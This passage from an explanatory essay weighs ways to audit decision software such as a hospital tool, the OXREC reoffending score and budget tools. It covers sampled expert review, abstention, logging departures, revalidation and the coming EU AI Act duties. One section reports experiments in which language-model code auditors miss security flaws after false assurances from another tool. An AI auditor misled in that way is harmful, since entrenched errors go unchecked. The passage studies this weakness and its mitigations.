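However, reviewers have to know which type of patient to sample. If the invented hospital lists fifty types that might cause trouble, checking four cases of each takes 200 reviews. Those reviews have a 97 percent chance of including an error if the affected type is on the list, compared with 33 percent for a random sample of 200.

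One wrong recommendation does not prove a lasting fault, because sound software also makes mistakes. At an ordinary error rate of 5 percent, four cases will include at least one error 19 percent of the time. If reviewers look at ten cases of each type and investigate any type with three or more errors, they will catch 99 percent of the types with a 60 percent error rate and wrongly suspect about 1 percent of the sound ones. For fifty types, that takes 500 reviews, or 125 hours at fifteen minutes each. Having nurses spend five minutes checking every patient would take 833 hours.

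Blind review can expose any kind of fault if an expert can see from the file that the recommendation is wrong. It is less useful for risk scores, because nobody can tell from one patient's file that a risk of 12 percent should be 15. Reviewers also miss whatever they leave out of the sample, as Services Australia's reviewers did with the automatic cancellations.

### Does expert review cancel the savings?

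The sampling figures support Byrnes and Robinson's objection for a small hospital that reviews only its own cases. If the hospital has 50 consultations a year and a visiting ethicist reviews one in ten at random, it would need about 300 years to complete 1,497 reviews.

A bug or a training-data gap affects every hospital that uses the program, so the hospitals can share the work of reviewing cases. If forty hospitals have 2,000 consultations a year between them and each review takes an ethicist an hour, reviewing every case would take 2,000 hours and could well cancel the savings. Reviewing a random sample of 1,497 would be little better.

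The ethicists could instead write invented cases of the types that worry them most, such as minors who refuse long-term treatment. They would need more than ten of each type, because ethicists sometimes disagree even with sound advice. In Anderson and Anderson's test, the four ethicists who had not worked on the program disagreed with it 15 percent of the time. If that is the normal rate, the ethicists could write twenty cases of each type and investigate any type with eight or more disagreements. This would catch 98 percent of types with a 60 percent disagreement rate and wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of types with the normal rate.

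Twenty types would then take 400 hours, a fifth of the time needed to review everything. A program with fixed rules gives the same answers until somebody changes it, so the hospitals would not have to repeat the whole review every year. Byrnes and Robinson's objection therefore fails for hospitals that pool their reviews, at least for the types of case their ethicists think of.

Writing the cases can also reveal what the program leaves out. An ethicist might write two cases that differ only in whether staff would have to use force once or twice a day for life. If the form has no field for this, she will find she cannot enter the difference.

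### Letting the software decline

Developers can also make software withhold a recommendation and pass the case to a person, which computer scientists call abstention. If the person would decide correctly, the software should decline when

chance of an error × harm done by an error > cost of a human decision

If an error does £500 worth of harm and a nurse's assessment costs £20, the software should decline to make a recommendation whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 4 percent.

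That chance is hard to estimate for an unfamiliar case. Software that declined only when a score was close to the threshold would still have scored the woman with 20 earlier admissions, because her predicted risk was 98 percent. Checking whether the training data contain similar cases is safer. No patient in those data had more than five admissions, so a limit of five would have been enough to exclude her. OXREC could have declined everyone without a previous conviction, because neither the Swedish nor the Dutch data included such people.

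Abstention helps with training-data gaps only when the inputs reveal them. A dialysis patient's record looks ordinary if the software has no field for dialysis. Language models have a similar problem, because a case can closely resemble a familiar one but differ in a single decisive fact. Abstention also doesn't catch swapped formulas, which produce wrong scores in ordinary cases.

If the invented hospital's software declined 3 percent of patients and a nurse took 20 minutes to assess each one, nurses would spend 100 hours a year on these assessments. Nurses who seldom assess patients unaided may also do it less well. But the hospital would get a list of unfamiliar cases, which reviewers could use to decide which types to sample. Abstention works even if recommendations are binding, because staff have no recommendation to follow in the declined cases.

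### Judging before seeing the advice

The Dutch inspectors warn that showing officers OXREC's score just before their final verdict can encourage anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure they have just seen. The software could instead record an officer's own verdict before displaying the score.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide first. In the 2021 experiment it cites, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The methods reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more. An institution that requires staff to decide first should therefore expect complaints, and some staff may enter a careless first verdict just to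 see the score.

Bad advice can still sway people who decide first. The physicians who used CORA answered every question before they saw CORA's answer, and they still abandoned 23 right answers.

Recording these verdicts would add little work for the Dutch service, because its officers already complete a structured assessment. One extra minute for each of 43,500 uses would take 725 hours a year. The stored verdicts would also show how often officers changed their minds after seeing the score, which the inspectors could not establish. Grouping the verdicts by type of case might have helped reveal the swapped formulas, but probably not the small error in the points for drug misuse.

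### Counting departures and complaints by case type

An institution can learn from departures only if somebody groups them, for example by type of patient. Suppose the invented hospital has 33 dialysis patients a year, and nurses depart from 5 percent of all recommendations but 30 percent of those for dialysis patients. The nurses would depart from about ten of the 33 recommendations, rather than the one or two expected at the overall rate. A clerk could see this in a table even if no single nurse noticed it.

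Counting how often people follow a system's recommendations is not enough to find errors early. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses Virginia judges who had a risk score when they sentenced people for felonies. The judges treated people with the same score differently along racial lines. The state counted how often judges complied, but did not require them to record their reasons in a form that others could assess. Only a later econometric study revealed the pattern.

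Lumbroso proposes that people record what would have led them to decide differently. A nurse might write that she arranged a visit despite a low score because the patient was on dialysis, and that she would not have if the patient's kidneys had been working. The extra sentence names the type of case and gives a reviewer something to test. The idea is sensible but largely untested, since the positive examples come from Lumbroso's own software projects and have no comparison group.

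Such a log can catch any fault that staff or claimants notice, but it misses reminders that never appear and wrong scores that look plausible. Where recommendations are binding, staff make few departures from them, so the institution has to rely on complaints.

Grouping cases by ethnicity is legally difficult because EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. In exceptional cases, makers of high-risk AI systems could already use this data to look for bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, if using the data is strictly necessary and they apply the same safeguards.

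### Fixed dates for validation

Validation compares predictions with outcomes, so it can reveal both training-data gaps and coding errors if analysts check each group separately. For example, OXREC gave some people outside prison a risk of 55.5 percent instead of 43.9. If the correct formula was well calibrated, the outcomes of 200 such people would probably have exposed the 11.6-point difference, because chance typically moves the rate in a group that size by only 3.5 points. The first two-year outcomes were available in 2020, five years before the service corrected the swap.

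The service had set no date to revalidate OXREC. It had also never done its own validation of the three tools it used for sex offenders. Other researchers had tested one of them, STATIC-99R, on Dutch records from 1995 to 2002 but had not checked its calibration. The inspectors found no evidence that anyone had tested the other two on Dutch offenders.

Each round of validation requires an analyst, access to outcome records, and enough time for the outcomes to occur, which is two years for a two-year prediction. Validation misses errors when outcomes are missing or when the recommendation itself caused them, as in the ECMO example. It is also of little use for ethical advice.

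A deadline also does little if missing it has no consequences. Idaho knew it had to recalibrate its budget tool every year and did not. An agency could set the software to stop producing scores on a certain date unless someone has validated it by then. That would be disruptive, but less so if staff knew the date a year ahead.

### Language models as auditors

Language models could make some of these checks much cheaper. A model can read all 10,000 of a hospital's cases, so the hospital can afford the 1,497 reviews that were too expensive to assign to ethicists. However, language models used as auditors can also defer to other tools.

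Liu and Gao tested this on 916 pairs of short pieces of code, each pair containing a version with a security flaw and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations carried out 16,572 audits, most of them with notes from a code-analysis program. Some of the notes were false, either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Being misled by false assurances is a serious weakness in an auditor of entrenched errors, which last because everything appears to be in order.

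Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. An instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify produced an 18-point gain at first, but the gain did not recur on new code. Checking every note in a separate request, and then showing the auditor which notes were wrong, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance.

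Checklists can also make reviews less accurate. In a preliminary test, one model judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly when it reasoned step by step. When it worked through a checklist, it got 5 or 6 right, because it declared more of the code safe after finishing the list.

These results suggest that a model should review cases blind, as a human expert would. A hospital would also need some human review, because Mugu and colleagues' results on medical ethics suggest that different models can make the same mistake.

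When two coded versions of a rule are compared, a language model can also write the second one. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that language models turned policy documents into machine-readable rules that closely matched human versions, but warns that the models can produce plausible rules that are wrong. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o struggled to find an inconsistency in American tax law without an expert's guidance. Detecting it reliably required a conventional logic program, with the language model helping to translate the statute.

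GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much stronger. It still makes sense to have a model write the second version and an ordinary program compare the two, so that nobody has to trust the model's judgment that they match.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will make some of these safeguards compulsory for high-risk systems, which include software that estimates whether someone will reoffend. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. If a system keeps learning after launch, Article 15 requires its makers to limit the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

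The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. The rule on feedback loops would not cover OXREC, which does not learn while in use, or the loop in which staff trust a system more and check it less.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. The amended text on EUR-Lex gives the new dates.

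| System | Date |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses that the Act lists, such as predicting reoffending | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin |

Most of the duties will therefore not apply to OXREC until twelve years after the Dutch probation service introduced it. The exemption for other older systems might also discourage suppliers from redesigning them, because a significant change would make all the duties apply to them.

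The Act may not even cover OXREC. The inspectors classify it as a high-risk AI system, but the probation service told them it was not AI because it does not keep learning. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) reject the service's reason because the Act's definition allows an AI system to adapt after launch but does not require it.

Bijlsma and colleagues find it harder to decide whether OXREC "infers" how to produce its output, as the definition also requires. Its developers used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s, to calculate the weight of each characteristic from the records of Swedish prisoners. The inspectors regard this as machine learning. But people chose the characteristics and the form of the model in advance, and Bijlsma and colleagues think it is defensible to read the definition more narrowly and exclude such tools. The European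 Commission's guidelines support the broader reading but are not binding.

The broad reading could extend the Act to everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals. The narrow reading would exempt software that can affect a person's liberty, which the Act was partly meant to regulate. Bijlsma and colleagues also question the inspectors' view that the three tools for sex offenders are not AI, because those tools rest on statistical research too. They expect the EU's Court of Justice to settle the matter. Until it does, an agency with a simple statistical tool can argue that the Act does not require any of these checks.
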